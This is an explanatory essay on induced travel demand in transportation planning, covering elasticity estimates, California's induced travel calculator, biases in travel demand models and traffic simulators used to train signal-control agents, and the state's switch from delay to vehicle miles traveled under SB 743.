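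In *Measuring Induced Travel Elasticities associated with Local Roads from Trip Generation*, Noland (2025) calculated an elasticity for the residential streets of a new development instead of estimating one from traffic data. He imagined a small exurban subdivision with 4.32 lane-kilometers of new streets, worked out how far its residents would drive to reach the exit, and compared the result with existing local roads in New Jersey and Maryland. The average elasticity is about 0.10 if each household makes two trips a day, 0.24 at five and 0.48 at ten. Households actually make about five trips a day, according to a national survey. Noland counted only the driving inside the subdivision, which leaves out most of each trip, so a low elasticity for residential streets doesn't mean that new subdivisions generate little driving.

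### Why an elasticity of 1 brings back the old speed

Suppose that average speed depends on how much traffic each lane carries. If lane-miles are R and VMT is Q, a constant elasticity ρ means that

Q = kRᵖ, with p = ρ,

where k is a constant that depends on everything else about the region. Dividing both sides by R gives the traffic per lane:

Q/R = kRᵖ⁻¹.

When the elasticity is 1, the exponent is zero, so Q/R equals k no matter how many lanes the region builds. Each lane carries as much traffic as before, so speed returns to its old level.

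If nobody changed their behavior, adding 10% to lane-miles would cut traffic per lane by 9.1%. At an elasticity of 0.8, the low end of Duranton and Turner's interval, traffic per lane falls by only 1.9%. At 1.2, it rises by 1.9%. Small differences can still matter on a road near capacity. At the downtown signal in the apartment example, 4% more cars added six seconds to the average delay.

The calculation assumes that new traffic spreads across the network and the day in the same pattern as existing traffic. Researchers mostly study vehicle miles traveled (VMT) because, as Manville notes, they have long had trouble assembling speed data for whole networks. VMT is thus an imperfect proxy for congestion in this research, since a region could add miles at midnight without slowing anybody down.

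Some researchers have measured speeds directly on particular roads. In urban California, speeds rose after roadwork and fell back to their earlier level in about a year, according to research that Manville cites. Suburbs take much longer than that to build, so the slowdown probably came from drivers switching from other routes and times. Dutch highways between cities kept their speed gains for six years.

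### The induced travel calculator

California uses these elasticities to predict how much driving a proposed highway project will add. The National Center for Sustainable Transportation, a research center at the University of California, Davis, built an online calculator for this purpose. It applies one formula:

added VMT = (new lane-miles ÷ existing lane-miles) × existing VMT × elasticity.

Suppose a region has 1,000 lane-miles of interstate that carry 5 billion vehicle-miles traveled (VMT) a year, and the state wants to add 20 lane-miles, a 2% increase. With an elasticity of 1, VMT would also rise by 2%, or 100 million a year. The calculator uses an elasticity of 0.75 for major highways that are not interstates, so the same figures would give an increase of 75 million for those highways.

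The region's existing lane-miles carry an average of 5 million VMT a year each, so at an elasticity of 1 the formula adds another 5 million for each new one. The estimated increase is therefore large even for a modest project in a busy region. Manville ran the calculator for a hypothetical expansion of 20 lane-miles around Riverside and San Bernardino, and the result was also about 100 million VMT a year.

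California now judges new highway capacity by the driving it adds. This can be expensive for an agency, which may have to pay for measures that offset 100 million miles of driving before it can build.

### Can one average describe every project?

In 2023 the Southern California Association of Governments, the region's planning agency, assembled eight academics and practitioners to advise it on induced travel. The immediate question was whether an elasticity of 1 was right for new toll lanes, but the panel spent much of its discussion on whether it was right for any road. Manville, who led the panel, reports that the academics mostly accepted the estimate and the practitioners mostly doubted it. One panelist wrote that the calculator's elasticity was "not correct and should not be generally applied."

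The practitioners mainly object that a national average cannot describe a particular road. Manville agrees that individual projects will differ from the average but thinks this is a poor reason to abandon it. Public health officials recommend vaccines based on their average effect, even though some people benefit less than others. He thinks an agency that wants an exception should give a specific reason why its project will induce less driving.

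This is a reasonable default, but it leaves the agency with a difficult task because there is little evidence on how much projects differ. Duranton and Turner's interval of 0.8 to 1.2 measures uncertainty about the average, and the range across individual projects could be much wider.

Critics have also said that the estimates ignore local land use, terrain and existing congestion. Manville replies that the regressions control for these factors, either directly or by comparing each region with itself over time. This answers only part of the objection. Controlling for terrain keeps hills from distorting the average, but finding out whether a hilly region responds less to a new lane than a flat one requires a separate test. Chang and colleagues (2023) used Duranton and Turner's data to test whether the response varies with existing traffic. They found elasticities from about 0.8 in the areas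 with the most driving to about 1.45 in others, though the 0.8 estimate was not statistically different from 1.

Evidence from individual roads also suggests that the effect of expansion varies. In *Applying Induced Travel Study in Urban Areas in Tennessee* (2026), Antipova, Mishra and colleagues evaluated 87 road expansions using traffic data from the ten years before and after each project. Traffic grew most on urban arterials with high speed limits and changed little on slower ones. On rural collectors, which link local roads to larger ones, it grew even where speeds were low, perhaps because the projects made new places easier to reach. The counts come from the expanded roads, so some of the growth may be traffic diverted from other roads.

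Another objection is that Americans' driving habits have changed since 2003, when Duranton and Turner's data end. Driving per person fell from 2004 to 2013, and Polzin (2023), in *Induced Travel Demand Induces Media Attention*, argues that telework and online shopping have made the response to new roads smaller than the old estimates suggest. Manville points out that people can drive less overall and still respond just as strongly to a new lane. High gas prices, for example, could reduce a region's total driving even if people there drove more than they would have without the new roads. Two of the later studies include years when driving was falling, and both found an elasticity of about 1. Neither covers the recent growth of telework, so Polzin could be right.

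Many practitioners would rather use travel demand models, which simulate a specific project in a specific region. Manville thinks the models would be worse for this purpose because they tend to underestimate induced travel. He also discloses that he is closer to an econometrician than a modeler.

#### What researchers have yet to test

The effect of small widenings is one of the main gaps in the evidence. California built far more new freeways in the 1960s than it does now, and recent projects mostly add lanes to existing routes. Added lanes might attract less driving than a new road does. The Japanese study found some evidence of this, though the difference was not large. However, Manville warns against lowering the estimate of induced travel for every small project, because ten projects of two lane-miles each give a region the same 20 lane-miles as one large project.

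There is also no direct evidence on how new toll lanes affect a region's total driving. Manville expects an elasticity of about 1, even though tolls discourage some trips, because many of the drivers who pay will have come from the adjacent free lanes, and other drivers will take the space they leave. This argument is plausible given how free lanes fill up, but it is untested at a regional scale.

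California's transportation department, Caltrans, is reconsidering some of its numbers. Its progress note *Updated Estimates of Induced Travel Demand from Roadway Expansions* (2026) describes research on three questions, scheduled for completion on November 30, 2026. One is whether the lower elasticity of 0.75 suits California's other major highways. Another is how to exclude trucks. If trucks account for 19% to 29% of the extra driving, as Duranton and Turner estimated, excluding them would reduce the 100 million VMT in the example to between 71 and 81 million.

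The formula may underestimate the new driving caused by widening bridges, tunnels and other bottlenecks. Adding two lanes to a half-mile bridge creates only one lane-mile, so the formula predicts little new driving. But the bridge may have been limiting traffic for miles on either side. Caltrans wants to know whether lane-miles are the right measure for such projects, and the researchers plan to use traffic data from several large California bridges and tunnels to find out.

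### Does a full road mean that the project failed?

Opponents of highway expansion often cite a widened road that has filled up again as proof that the project failed. Polzin objects that people make the new trips for good reasons. Drivers may reach a better job or get home in time for dinner, and employers can hire from a larger area. If these trips are worth making, he argues, it is misleading to treat them as waste.

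Economists have a standard way to value such trips, known as the rule of half. Suppose the cost of a trip, including the driver's time, falls from c₀ to c₁, and the number of trips rises from Q₀ to Q₁. Existing drivers gain the full saving, c₀ − c₁, on every trip. A new driver gains less. Somebody who almost made the trip at the old cost gains nearly the full saving, while somebody who only just decides to make it at the new cost gains almost nothing. If demand follows a straight line between these two cases, the average new driver gains half. The total benefit is

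B = Q₀(c₀ − c₁) + ½(Q₁ − Q₀)(c₀ − c₁) = ½(c₀ − c₁)(Q₀ + Q₁).

Suppose 100,000 people a day make a trip that costs each of them $10 in time and fuel. A new lane lowers the cost to $9, and 6,000 more people make the trip. The benefit is half of $1 times the sum of the old and new daily trip counts (206,000), or $103,000 a day. Ten years later, traffic has grown to 110,000 trips a day and the cost is back to $10, so the benefit is now zero despite the 10,000 additional trips.

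The new trips may each be worth about $10 to the people who make them, but they also cost $10. Anybody who valued a trip at much more than that would have made it before the lane opened. With an elasticity of 1, a region can therefore have many more useful trips and almost no net gain to drivers.

Duranton and Turner's model leads to the same conclusion. In equilibrium, drivers add trips until the last one is worth just what it costs. If a region adds 10% to its lanes, gets 10% more driving and ends up with the same cost per mile, there must have been many possible trips worth about that much. In economic terms, demand for driving is very elastic, as Duranton and Turner (2009) found for whole cities in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, an earlier version of their study.

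The rule of half still allows for some of the benefits Polzin describes. Drivers gain during the years before the road fills up again. Manville cites an estimate that the temporary speed gains on the Dutch highways were worth about 40% of what the highways cost. People who used to leave home at five in the morning to avoid traffic gain if they can leave at seven, even if the drive takes just as long, but an analyst who counts only driving time will miss this. Residents of a side street may also gain when through traffic moves to the highway. However, the new trips cause pollution and crashes, and drivers do not bear all of the harm.

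New traffic is weak evidence that a project failed. At an elasticity of 0.5, a widened road attracts many new drivers and everyone still travels faster. To judge the project, an agency needs to know how the combined time and expense of a trip changed. If it returned to its old level within a few years, the project failed to provide lasting relief from congestion, and carrying more people does little to make up for that.

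### Drivers are responding, and nobody is cheating

A highway agency can get this result even if it measures delay accurately, builds the lane it promised and sincerely expects traffic to improve. Drivers use the road because it is faster, not to defeat the agency's target, and most of them have probably never heard of level of service. In reinforcement learning terms, the agency is the optimizer and the drivers are part of its environment, so their response is a case of causal Goodhart rather than gaming. An agency games the measure when it adjusts the inputs to a traffic study until its project passes. An auditor could catch that by checking the inputs, but would find nothing wrong with an honest project that later filled up with traffic.

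The simulated cars that parked on the on-ramp kept average speed high for as long as they stayed there, but a widened road may reduce delay only for a while. The project looks like a success if the agency measures delay a month after the lane opens, but the delay may have returned ten years later. The agency has to keep measuring for years, and include the surrounding roads, to know whether the new lane reduced delay.

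## Forecasts and simulators that hold travel demand fixed

A travel demand model is a computer simulation that planners use to forecast how many trips people in a region will make, where they will go and how they will get there. To judge a new lane, planners run the model with and without it and treat the difference as the lane's effect. If the model omits some of the ways people respond to a faster road, the forecast will underestimate new driving and overestimate the reduction in delay. Cutting delay then looks like a better goal than it is, because the forecast holds fixed the behavior that would bring the delay back. Simulators for training traffic-control agents often omit these responses too.

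### Which steps receive the new travel times

The classic model has four steps. Trip generation uses population and jobs to predict how many trips begin in each part of the region. Trip distribution gives each trip a destination, and mode choice predicts whether the traveler drives, takes transit, walks or cycles. Route assignment then puts the trips on particular roads, assuming that everyone takes the quickest route given everyone else's choices.

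The early steps depend on travel times, which the model can calculate only after it has put traffic on the roads. Planners therefore start with assumed times, run all the steps, and feed the resulting times back into the earlier steps for another pass. A new lane makes trips faster in the first pass, and the forecast of new driving depends on which steps receive those faster times.

| Stage | What it covers | Do new travel times reach it? |
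|---|---|---|
| Land use (an input) | Where people live and work | Rarely |
| Trip generation | How many trips people make | Rarely in four-step models |
| Trip distribution | Where each trip goes | In some models, including many in California |
| Mode choice | Car, transit, walking or cycling | Usually |
| Route assignment | Which roads drivers take | Yes, as a standard part of the step |

A model whose feedback stops at mode choice can forecast that a bus rider will start driving, but not that anyone will choose a more distant destination. *Assessment of California MPO Travel Demand Forecasting Models* (Handy, Kim and Byrd, 2024) reviewed the models of all 18 of California's regional planning agencies. Nine agencies use four-step models, two use hybrids, and seven use activity-based models, which simulate each person's schedule for a day. The activity-based models usually feed new travel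 times back to every stage except land use. Only one of the 18 models has explicit feedback to land use.

Planners have commonly used the same map of future homes and jobs for model runs with and without a freeway widening. If that map already shows a large suburb at the far end of the freeway, its residents drive in both runs, so their driving isn't counted as an effect of the widening. McCahill points out in *We don't need to overthink induced demand to act on it* that the assumed suburb may also justify the widening that would make the suburb possible to build.

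McCahill also notes that forecasts overestimate traffic more often than they underestimate it. They can still be biased against induced travel, because a forecast can overestimate total traffic while underestimating how much a project adds. Suppose a model predicts 118,000 cars a day without a new lane and 120,000 with it, when the true figures would be 100,000 and 110,000. The forecast for the widened road is 10,000 cars too high, but the predicted increase from the lane is only 2,000 cars instead of 10,000.

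### How much driving the forecasts miss

Litman (2020), in *Failing to Account for Induced Traffic, Even When the Public Demands It*, describes a review by Jamey Volker and co-authors of the environmental documents for five highway projects. The documents mostly ignored induced travel unless the public raised it. Three gave an estimate, and all three were well below what the research would suggest, two of them by orders of magnitude.

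A forecast for Interstate 5 in Orange County has a similar gap. In 2024, analysts used the county's model to predict that 16 new lane-miles of toll lanes would add 7.4 million VMT a year, or about 460,000 per lane-mile. The induced travel calculator gave 8.6 million per lane-mile for the Los Angeles region (Streetsblog SF, 2021), or about 138 million for the same project. The calculator uses an elasticity of 1 for interstates, so an existing interstate lane-mile in the region also carries roughly 8.6 million VMT a year. The county's forecast therefore implies an elasticity of about 0.05. The calculator's average could be wrong for this project, but 0.05 is far below even Cervero's unusually low estimate of 0.4.

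Rodier, Gibb and Zhang (2025), in *Sensitivity Testing of Induced Highway Travel*, got a more encouraging result from the Sacramento region's activity-based model. They added about 130 lane-miles to badly congested highways, a 1.09% increase in the region's modeled lane-miles. With three passes through the model, its normal setting, daily driving rose by 1.07%, an elasticity of 0.98. The elasticity was 0.83 with two passes and only 0.09 with one, because in a single pass the simulated travelers chose their trips before the model had given them the faster travel times. Using five passes instead of three made little difference. Stopping after one pass would have missed about nine-tenths of the new driving that the model predicted with three.

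The model did less well when planners added lanes across the whole region, including on roads with little congestion. Those tests produced an elasticity of only 0.1, or 0.3 in a draft of the next version. Rodier and colleagues think a model needs a land-use response to capture the full effect of expansion on that scale, and the Sacramento model has none.

Even with an elasticity of 0.98, the Sacramento model could also leave out much of the driving that a new highway lane attracts. Duranton and Turner compared interstate driving with interstate lanes, whereas the Sacramento elasticity compares all driving with all the roads in the model, including ordinary city streets. Each new lane-mile in the test added about 4,900 vehicle miles a day, close to the average for the whole network, but a highway lane normally carries far more. In the San Francisco area, the calculator's estimate for an interstate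 is about 21,000 vehicle miles a day for each new lane-mile, although Sacramento's highways may be less busy.

Random variation in a model's results can also hide the effect of a small project. Activity-based models pick each person's choices at random from calculated probabilities, so results differ from run to run. Ten runs of the same Sacramento scenario gave totals from 0.06% below to 0.09% above the usual figure. In a test of the draft model, widening one busy boulevard added about 0.09% to regional driving, which is no larger than that random variation. Analysts can remove some of the noise by using the same random seed for the runs with and without the project, or average it out over many runs. Caltrans (2025) reviewed how its own projects use regional models and found that project teams seldom test for this noise.

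Leaving out feedback also makes forecasts overstate how much a project will reduce delay. Volker and Handy (2025), in *Review of the Travel Demand Model Benchmarking Method*, cite Rodier's tests of three regional models, in which omitting the land-use response overstated the reduction in travel time by as much as 236%. They also cite a comparison of forecasts with traffic counts for hundreds of road projects in the United States and Europe. For projects that added capacity, the counts were higher than the forecasts on average. The counts cover only the first years after opening, so later development cannot explain the difference.

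### The modelers' case

Modelers object that an average cannot describe a particular road. They also point out that an elasticity is estimated from places that built roads decades ago. A travel demand model can compare a region's future with and without the project. It can also predict which roads the traffic will use and how fast it will move, which engineers need to know to size an interchange and estimate pollution. The calculator gives only a total, and it does not cover rural counties or projects that add no lanes.

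Fehr & Peers' *Induced Vehicle Travel Impact Analysis* (2022), guidance from a consulting firm, treats elasticities and travel demand models as having different strengths that practitioners must reconcile. LA Metro (2023) recommended using both for projects that add lanes, with the elasticity adjusted to local conditions. The agency acknowledged that a travel demand model "may not fully capture long-term induced VMT."

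Manville replies that an average can err in either direction, while a model with missing feedback will tend to give a low answer every time. A local forecast is also less grounded in observation than it sounds. It starts with survey data, but then relies on predictions of the population, the economy and how future residents will react to a road that hasn't been built.

An expert panel advising Caltrans thought in 2020 that some California models could estimate induced travel reasonably well. Volker and Handy conclude that effectively none of the models now in use passes Caltrans' checklist, which requires future land use to respond to travel time. The elasticity is therefore the better way to estimate total induced travel, and the model is more useful for showing where the traffic will go.

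### Adjusting the forecast by hand

Modelers know about the missing feedback and often correct for it after running the model, a step they call an off-model adjustment. Caltrans (2020) advised analysts to compensate for a model's deficiencies "using the best available information or tools." Caltrans has since issued a second edition of that guidance and published a *Q&A* (2025) about it.

The correction may come from a separate land-use model, a panel of experts or the modeler's own judgment. Each source involves choices with no obviously correct answer, such as whom to put on the panel and what to do when its members disagree. Statisticians call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. An agency that has to pay to offset induced driving would prefer a low estimate, and it can get one without anybody lying if its analysts keep refining a high number until it seems reasonable.

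An adjustment to the forecast for toll lanes on Interstate 680, east of San Francisco, shows how much can depend on such choices. The analysts began with the calculator's estimate for 6.41 new lane-miles of ordinary freeway, about 136,000 vehicle miles a day. They then adjusted the county's four-step model to match it, using the formula

extra trips = trips on the affected road × travel time saved × 0.0064.

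They found the factor of 0.0064 by trial and error, and it brought the model within 1.9% of the calculator. But when they applied the same factor to the proposed toll lanes, the largest estimate was only about 103,000 miles a day, for a design with roughly 7.5 new lane-miles, while the calculator would give about 159,000 for that length. They assumed that toll lanes save less time than free ones and therefore attract less driving, and they apparently adjusted only rush-hour trips. Volker and Handy dispute that assumption and think that adjusting only rush-hour trips would leave out real driving.

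Needing to adjust a model is not by itself a sign of bad faith. Manville points out that climate scientists also tune large models after the fact. He suggests that modelers commit to an adjustment before they see the first result, or at least publish every adjustment they tried. In *Calculating and Forecasting Induced Vehicle Miles of Travel Resulting from Highway Projects* (Deakin, Dock and colleagues, 2020), Caltrans' expert panel would accept a difference of up to 20% between a model and the calculator. For a larger difference, the panel wanted what its members called "storytelling with guardrails," an explanation backed by data.

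Outsiders can rarely check whether an agency has met that standard. The main analysis of driving for the Orange County project is a page and a half long, its technical memo is available only on request, and the public cannot run the model. The 2025 Caltrans review of four recent projects found that their documents did not clearly explain how analysts had modified the regional models. Duranton and Turner, by contrast, published their data and code along with more than 160 alternative regressions.

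### Retiming a signal when drivers can change routes

A forecast can go wrong even when the number of trips is fixed, because drivers can still change routes. M.J. Smith showed in 1979 that common ways of setting signals, including minimizing delay, can reduce how much traffic a network can carry once drivers respond. In 1981, T.J. Dickson showed that repeatedly retiming signals and letting drivers choose new routes can increase total travel time.

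Suppose 1,200 cars an hour travel downtown by one of two routes, which meet at a signal. The short route takes 10 minutes plus the wait at the signal, and the long route takes 12.1 minutes plus the wait. At the signal, the short route has one lane, which could pass 1,800 cars an hour if the light were always green, and the long route has four, which could pass 7,200. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the wait in minutes be six times the ratio of flow to capacity, and ignore the time lost when the light changes.

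At first the short route has a third of the green time, so its capacity is 600 cars an hour and the long route's is 4,800. Drivers settle at 320 cars on the short route and 880 on the long one. The waits are 3.2 and 1.1 minutes, and both trips take 13.2 minutes, so nobody gains by switching.

An engineer now counts the cars and finds the green times that minimize total delay for those counts. This plan raises the short route's share of green time from 33% to 42%, because its drivers wait longest. Average delay falls by about 3%, as long as nobody changes route. But the short route takes 12.5 minutes and the long one 13.4, so drivers switch to the short route until the travel times are equal again.

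| | Green for short route | Cars on short route | Short trip | Long trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retiming | 33% | 320 | 13.20 min | 13.20 min |
| Retimed, same routes | 42% | 320 | 12.53 min | 13.37 min |
| After drivers switch | 42% | 409 | 13.24 min | 13.24 min |
| After ten such rounds | 88% | 965 | 13.67 min | 13.67 min |

Every driver's trip is now slightly longer than before the engineer intervened. If the engineer counts again, the short route is busier and appears to need still more green time. After ten rounds, everyone's trip is almost half a minute longer than at the start. The signal's capacity also falls from 5,400 cars an hour to about 2,500, because most of the green time goes to an approach with one lane.

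The algebra shows why. Let h be the long route's share of the green and x the number of cars an hour on the short route. Drivers stop switching when

10 + x / [300(1 − h)] = 12.1 + (1,200 − x) / (1,200h).

Solving for x and putting it back into either side gives everyone's travel time:

T = 10 + 4(1 + 2.1h) / (1 + 3h).

T falls as h rises, so drivers would benefit if the engineer gave more green to the long route. Minimizing delay for the latest traffic count gives that route less green every time. But if the long route took more than 13 minutes without the wait, giving more green to the short route would help.

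Smith proposed a different rule, which sets green times so that delay multiplied by the approach's full-green capacity is equal on every approach. In this example, the rule would keep shifting green time to the wide road, and trip times would fall toward 13.1 minutes. The engineer could apply it using the same traffic counts, without forecasting drivers' routes.

### The trip list in a traffic simulator

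Researchers usually train traffic-control agents in simulators that move individual cars second by second. These simulators can look more realistic than a four-step model, but they normally start with a list of trips supplied in advance, while a four-step model has to predict the trips.

SUMO, an open-source simulator from the German Aerospace Center, reads a file that lists each vehicle's departure time and either its route or its origin and destination. By default, a car keeps the route it started with. Users can let cars reroute around congestion, or run the simulation repeatedly until drivers have little to gain by switching routes. Neither option changes how many trips people make or where they go.

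CityFlow, a simulator built to run large reinforcement learning experiments quickly, takes a list of routes and the times at which cars enter them. Flow, from the University of California, Berkeley, connects simulators such as SUMO to reinforcement learning software, and Pan and colleagues used it for their highway experiments. Flow users typically set how many cars enter a road each hour. In Flow's ring-road task, 22 cars drive around a loop that no car can join or leave, so faster traffic cannot attract more drivers.

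Some research tools model more of how travelers respond to changes in traffic. MATSim, a simulator of daily travel, repeats the same day many times while simulated people revise their routes, departure times and modes of travel. In RouteRL, a newer framework built on SUMO, simulated human drivers reconsider their routes from one day to the next while automated vehicles learn theirs. A researcher could use either tool to test whether a signal controller still works after drivers adjust. In their usual form, though, both start with a given set of travelers and trips, so they leave out new trips and new suburbs.

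### What an agent trained on fixed trips has improved

Suppose an agent controls the signal in the two-route example and trains on the original 320 and 880 cars. If it learns well, it will find the engineer's first plan and reduce delay by about 3%. Its designers can fairly say that it reduces delay for those 1,200 trips on those routes, compared with the old timing, but not that it would reduce delay in the city, where the same plan would make everybody's trip longer.

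An improvement predicted with fixed trips may still last, though the simulator cannot show how much of it would. Traffic could stay smoother on a road with no good alternative and few people waiting to use it. Retiming signals may also attract less driving than adding a lane, but elasticities from highway research cannot settle this because they measure how driving responds to added lane-miles.

Training for longer on the same trips would not help, and training on real streets might not either. A training episode in traffic control often covers an hour or so. Drivers may take weeks to change their routes and years to move house, so the harm from their response comes after the episode ends and does not affect the agent's reward. If the designers retrain the agent on each new traffic count, they could repeat the engineer's ten rounds.

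Designers can do a partial check without predicting how demand will respond to the new controller. They can let simulated drivers choose new routes under the trained controller, then add 5% or 10% more cars and compare the delay with that of the old controller at the original volume. If 5% more traffic erases the improvement, the claim that the controller reduces delay depends on the untested assumption that demand will grow by less than 5%.

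## California's replacement of delay by miles driven

In 2013 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 743 (SB 743), which led the state to replace vehicle delay with vehicle miles traveled (VMT) in its environmental reviews. Developers and highway agencies now estimate how much driving a project will cause, and if it is too much, they have to reduce or offset it where they can. The change fixed some of the worst results of judging projects by delay, but VMT is also a proxy with its own faults.

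### From the 2013 law to the 2020 deadline

SB 743 required the governor's planning office to write new guidelines for measuring transportation impacts under CEQA, the state's environmental review law. The office chose vehicle miles traveled (VMT), and the state adopted the guidelines in 2018. From then on, agencies could not treat drivers' delay as a significant environmental impact of a development. Local governments had until July 1, 2020 to start using the new measure.

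The planning office also published an advisory in 2018 with suggested pass marks. New homes should generate at least 15% less driving per person than existing ones, and new shops should not increase total driving in their area. Under the guidelines, most projects within half a mile of a major transit stop are presumed to pass. A per-person limit makes sense for housing because a new building's residents would otherwise live and drive somewhere else.

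Under the delay test, the 100 downtown apartments in the earlier example failed and the 100 houses beyond the edge of the city passed. Suppose the apartments hold 200 people and the houses 300. If the region's residents average 20 vehicle miles a day each, the pass mark under the miles-driven test is 17 miles a day per resident.

| | Downtown apartments | Houses beyond the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles a day | 1,200 | 10,800 |
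| Miles a day per resident | 6 | 36 |
| Result of the delay test | Fail | Pass |
| Result of the VMT test | Pass | Fail |

The developer of the houses would have to cut or offset 19 miles a day per resident, or 5,700 in total.

For road projects, the 2018 guidelines let each agency choose its own measure. Caltrans chose VMT for projects that add capacity to state highways. In a document Manville quotes, Caltrans describes the policy as treating "traffic as the pollutant." A county that widens one of its own roads can still choose another measure.

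SB 743 changed only environmental review. Cities can still require a minimum LOS grade in their general plans and permit rules, and they can still charge developers for road improvements.

### How cities and counties responded

Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy (2024), in *Using Vehicle Miles Traveled Instead of Level of Service as a Metric*, obtained information on 274 of California's 539 local jurisdictions. All 274 acknowledged the switch from level of service to vehicle miles traveled (VMT). About 81% had adopted or were adopting VMT thresholds, and 181 (66%) already had specific ones. The other 265 jurisdictions may have been further behind, but even if none of them had acted, a third of the state's local governments had specific VMT thresholds.

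Analysts already had some practice estimating VMT, which probably made the switch easier. Volker and colleagues reviewed 249 environmental reports from before the switch became mandatory and found VMT estimates in 64% of them, almost always as a step toward estimating air pollution or greenhouse gases. Local governments could also copy the state's suggested thresholds, and most adopted something close to them. Some reduced the work by cooperating with their neighbors. Small and rural jurisdictions had more trouble because they had fewer staff, more driving to begin with and fewer practical ways to reduce it.

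Few jurisdictions planned to check the results. Although 145 of them gave developers some guidance on reducing VMT, only 38% mentioned a requirement to monitor the reductions, and most of those said almost nothing about how. A city can therefore approve a building because its developer promises bus passes, and never learn whether the residents drive less. Counting cars at the driveway is the simplest check, but it doesn't show how far they go. Travel surveys and phone location data can fill that gap, though Volker and colleagues found no method that works well in every respect.

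Local governments also kept the old measure, LOS, outside environmental review. All 171 jurisdictions with information on the subject still used it. A survey summarized in Caltrans' *The Role of Level of Service in Post-SB 743 California* (2024) found that 83% of responding jurisdictions still required an LOS analysis of individual projects for permitting. Only 15% had reduced their LOS requirements and the resulting costs to developers. McCahill notes in *Moving from LOS to VMT is more complicated than it might seem* that engineers still need a measure of delay to time traffic signals. He also cites an earlier survey in which almost half of local officials planned to keep using LOS to set traffic fees.

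The developer of the downtown apartments could therefore pass environmental review and still have to pay for a wider junction. The developer still benefits, because an LOS study outside CEQA can be shorter and cheaper, and opponents can no longer challenge the environmental review over delay. But a city that applies both tests has added miles driven to its measures without replacing delay.

### Housing, driving and highways since the change

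There is little evidence on whether the reform led to more housing or less driving. The Caltrans survey comes closest, but it reports officials' impressions. In the survey, 66% of jurisdictions said the combined cost to developers of analyzing and mitigating VMT and LOS impacts was higher than before SB 743, including 26% who said it was much higher. Only 15% said it was lower, and these jurisdictions were more likely to be dense and urban.

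Officials also split almost evenly on whether fewer (42%) or more (43%) projects would have significant transportation impacts. For many jurisdictions, the burden had shifted toward low-density places and neighborhoods far from transit, as the reform intended. These results don't show how many apartments developers built because of the change.

A stronger study would compare housing approvals in cities that switched early, such as San Francisco, with approvals in similar cities that waited. It would have to separate the reform's effects from those of the pandemic, which began a few months before the 2020 deadline and changed both commuting and the housing market. More recent data will be even harder to interpret because in 2025 the state exempted many infill housing projects from CEQA, so neither test now applies to them.

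California is still widening highways. Susan Handy, a transportation researcher who supports better accounting of induced travel, attributes this mostly to politics in *Let's be Honest About Highway Expansions*, from the UC Davis Institute of Transportation Studies. She draws on a dissertation by Amy Lee, who interviewed more than 50 state, regional and local officials and found causes including strong economic interests, public demands for solutions and short-sighted decisions. CEQA also lets an agency approve a project whose impact it cannot fully mitigate if it finds that the benefits outweigh the harm, so a high VMT estimate can make a highway more expensive or embarrassing to approve but doesn't prohibit it.

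Streetsblog California's *Streetsblog Endorsement* (2026), an advocacy piece, lists several highways that environmental review stopped or changed. Most of these are poor evidence for VMT. San Diego's regional planners gave up on widening State Route 94 in 2000, long before SB 743, and the dispute over widening Highway 101 through Richardson Grove concerns old-growth redwoods.

Interstate 80 between Sacramento and Davis is a more relevant case. Caltrans plans to add a lane in each direction, and environmental groups have challenged the project in court. Jeanie Ward-Waller, a former Caltrans deputy director, alleges that the agency classified related widening work as pavement maintenance, which would have let it avoid environmental review. She is suing over her 2023 removal from that post, and the trial began in November 2026, according to Newton (2026), in *Former Caltrans Executive's Whistleblower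 Lawsuit Puts Agency's Highway-Widening Culture on Trial*. Former Caltrans leaders deny that they removed her for objecting. Ward-Waller sits on the board of the nonprofit that publishes Newton's article, which relies on other outlets' reporting. If her account of the classification is right, Caltrans never applied the better measure to that work, so the measure made no difference there.

### The case for counting miles

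Manville opposes treating VMT as a form of pollution but acknowledges that the measure has practical advantages. Governments have decades of data on VMT but not on many pollutants. More driving usually goes with more of the harms that environmental reviews are meant to catch, and California will find it hard to meet its climate goals unless people drive less. Manville also thinks VMT is almost certainly a better measure than LOS of the harm that development projects do to others.

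VMT also counts the whole length of a trip and reflects how far people live from the places they need to reach, which the delay test fails to do. McCahill quotes Litman, Shebeeb and Milam, who say the aim is to reduce how much people need to travel to reach services and activities. But low VMT can also mean that people have stopped making trips they would like to make.

Some critics objected early on that the state was ignoring congestion. Econlib's *Great Moments in Cost/Benefit Analysis* quotes Randal O'Toole, who imagined that denser housing reduced driving per person by 1% but added millions of hours a year to all other travel. He complained that planners would call that a victory. Some readers replied that time lost in traffic is not an environmental impact, so an environmental review is the wrong place to count it. That is a good defense of SB 743, especially since cities kept measuring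 delay elsewhere. O'Toole's example still shows why a city should not make low VMT its only transportation goal.

### Manville's objections

VMT gives every mile the same weight. Manville compares an electric car carrying four people on an empty freeway at night with a gasoline car carrying one person over the same stretch at rush hour. The second trip does far more harm, but both trips add the same VMT. In Pan and colleagues' terms, VMT is a misweighted proxy for the harm that driving causes.

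Vehicle miles traveled (VMT) also leaves out the benefits of travel. VMT rises when a low-income family in a car-dependent city buys its first car, even though the car may let a parent take a better job. VMT can fall because a region builds excellent transit or because a recession puts people out of work. Manville adds that Los Angeles could reduce VMT by confiscating every third car, which would do enormous harm to its residents.

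Several members of the expert panel Manville led shared this unease about VMT, including academics who accepted the state's estimates of induced travel. One of these academics had helped produce those estimates.

Handy agrees that extra driving benefits the drivers, but argues that the harm to other people cancels out some or all of that benefit. Defenders can add that CEQA exists to identify harm, and that officials can weigh a project's benefits when they decide whether to approve it. This answers part of the objection, but officials can weigh the benefits only after the agency has had to look for feasible ways to offset the driving.

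Manville gives the example, credited to planning professor Brian Taylor, of a highway agency that builds two new freeway lanes and drops boulders across them. The lanes carry no traffic, so they add no VMT and need no offset. If the agency removed the boulders and charged a toll, the lanes would be useful, but the agency would have to offset the driving they induced. A strict VMT test therefore favors the blocked lanes over the tolled ones.

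Defenders of the rule might reply that nobody would build such a road, and that the rule works because it discourages new freeways. Manville answers that this changes the goal from less driving to fewer roads. If the state wants fewer roads, he argues, it should say so, because a limit on VMT only reduces road building indirectly and leaves agencies room to get around it. He would rather charge drivers directly for congestion and pollution, and he expects better measures of harm to make new freeways harder to justify.

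### How agencies earn credit for reducing driving

An agency that expects to add driving can compensate by funding measures meant to reduce it elsewhere, such as better transit or affordable housing. Manville doubts that many of these measures work. He finds little evidence that new light rail reduces VMT. Housing near transit can reduce it, but he expects market-rate housing to do so more than affordable housing, because people with higher incomes drive more to begin with.

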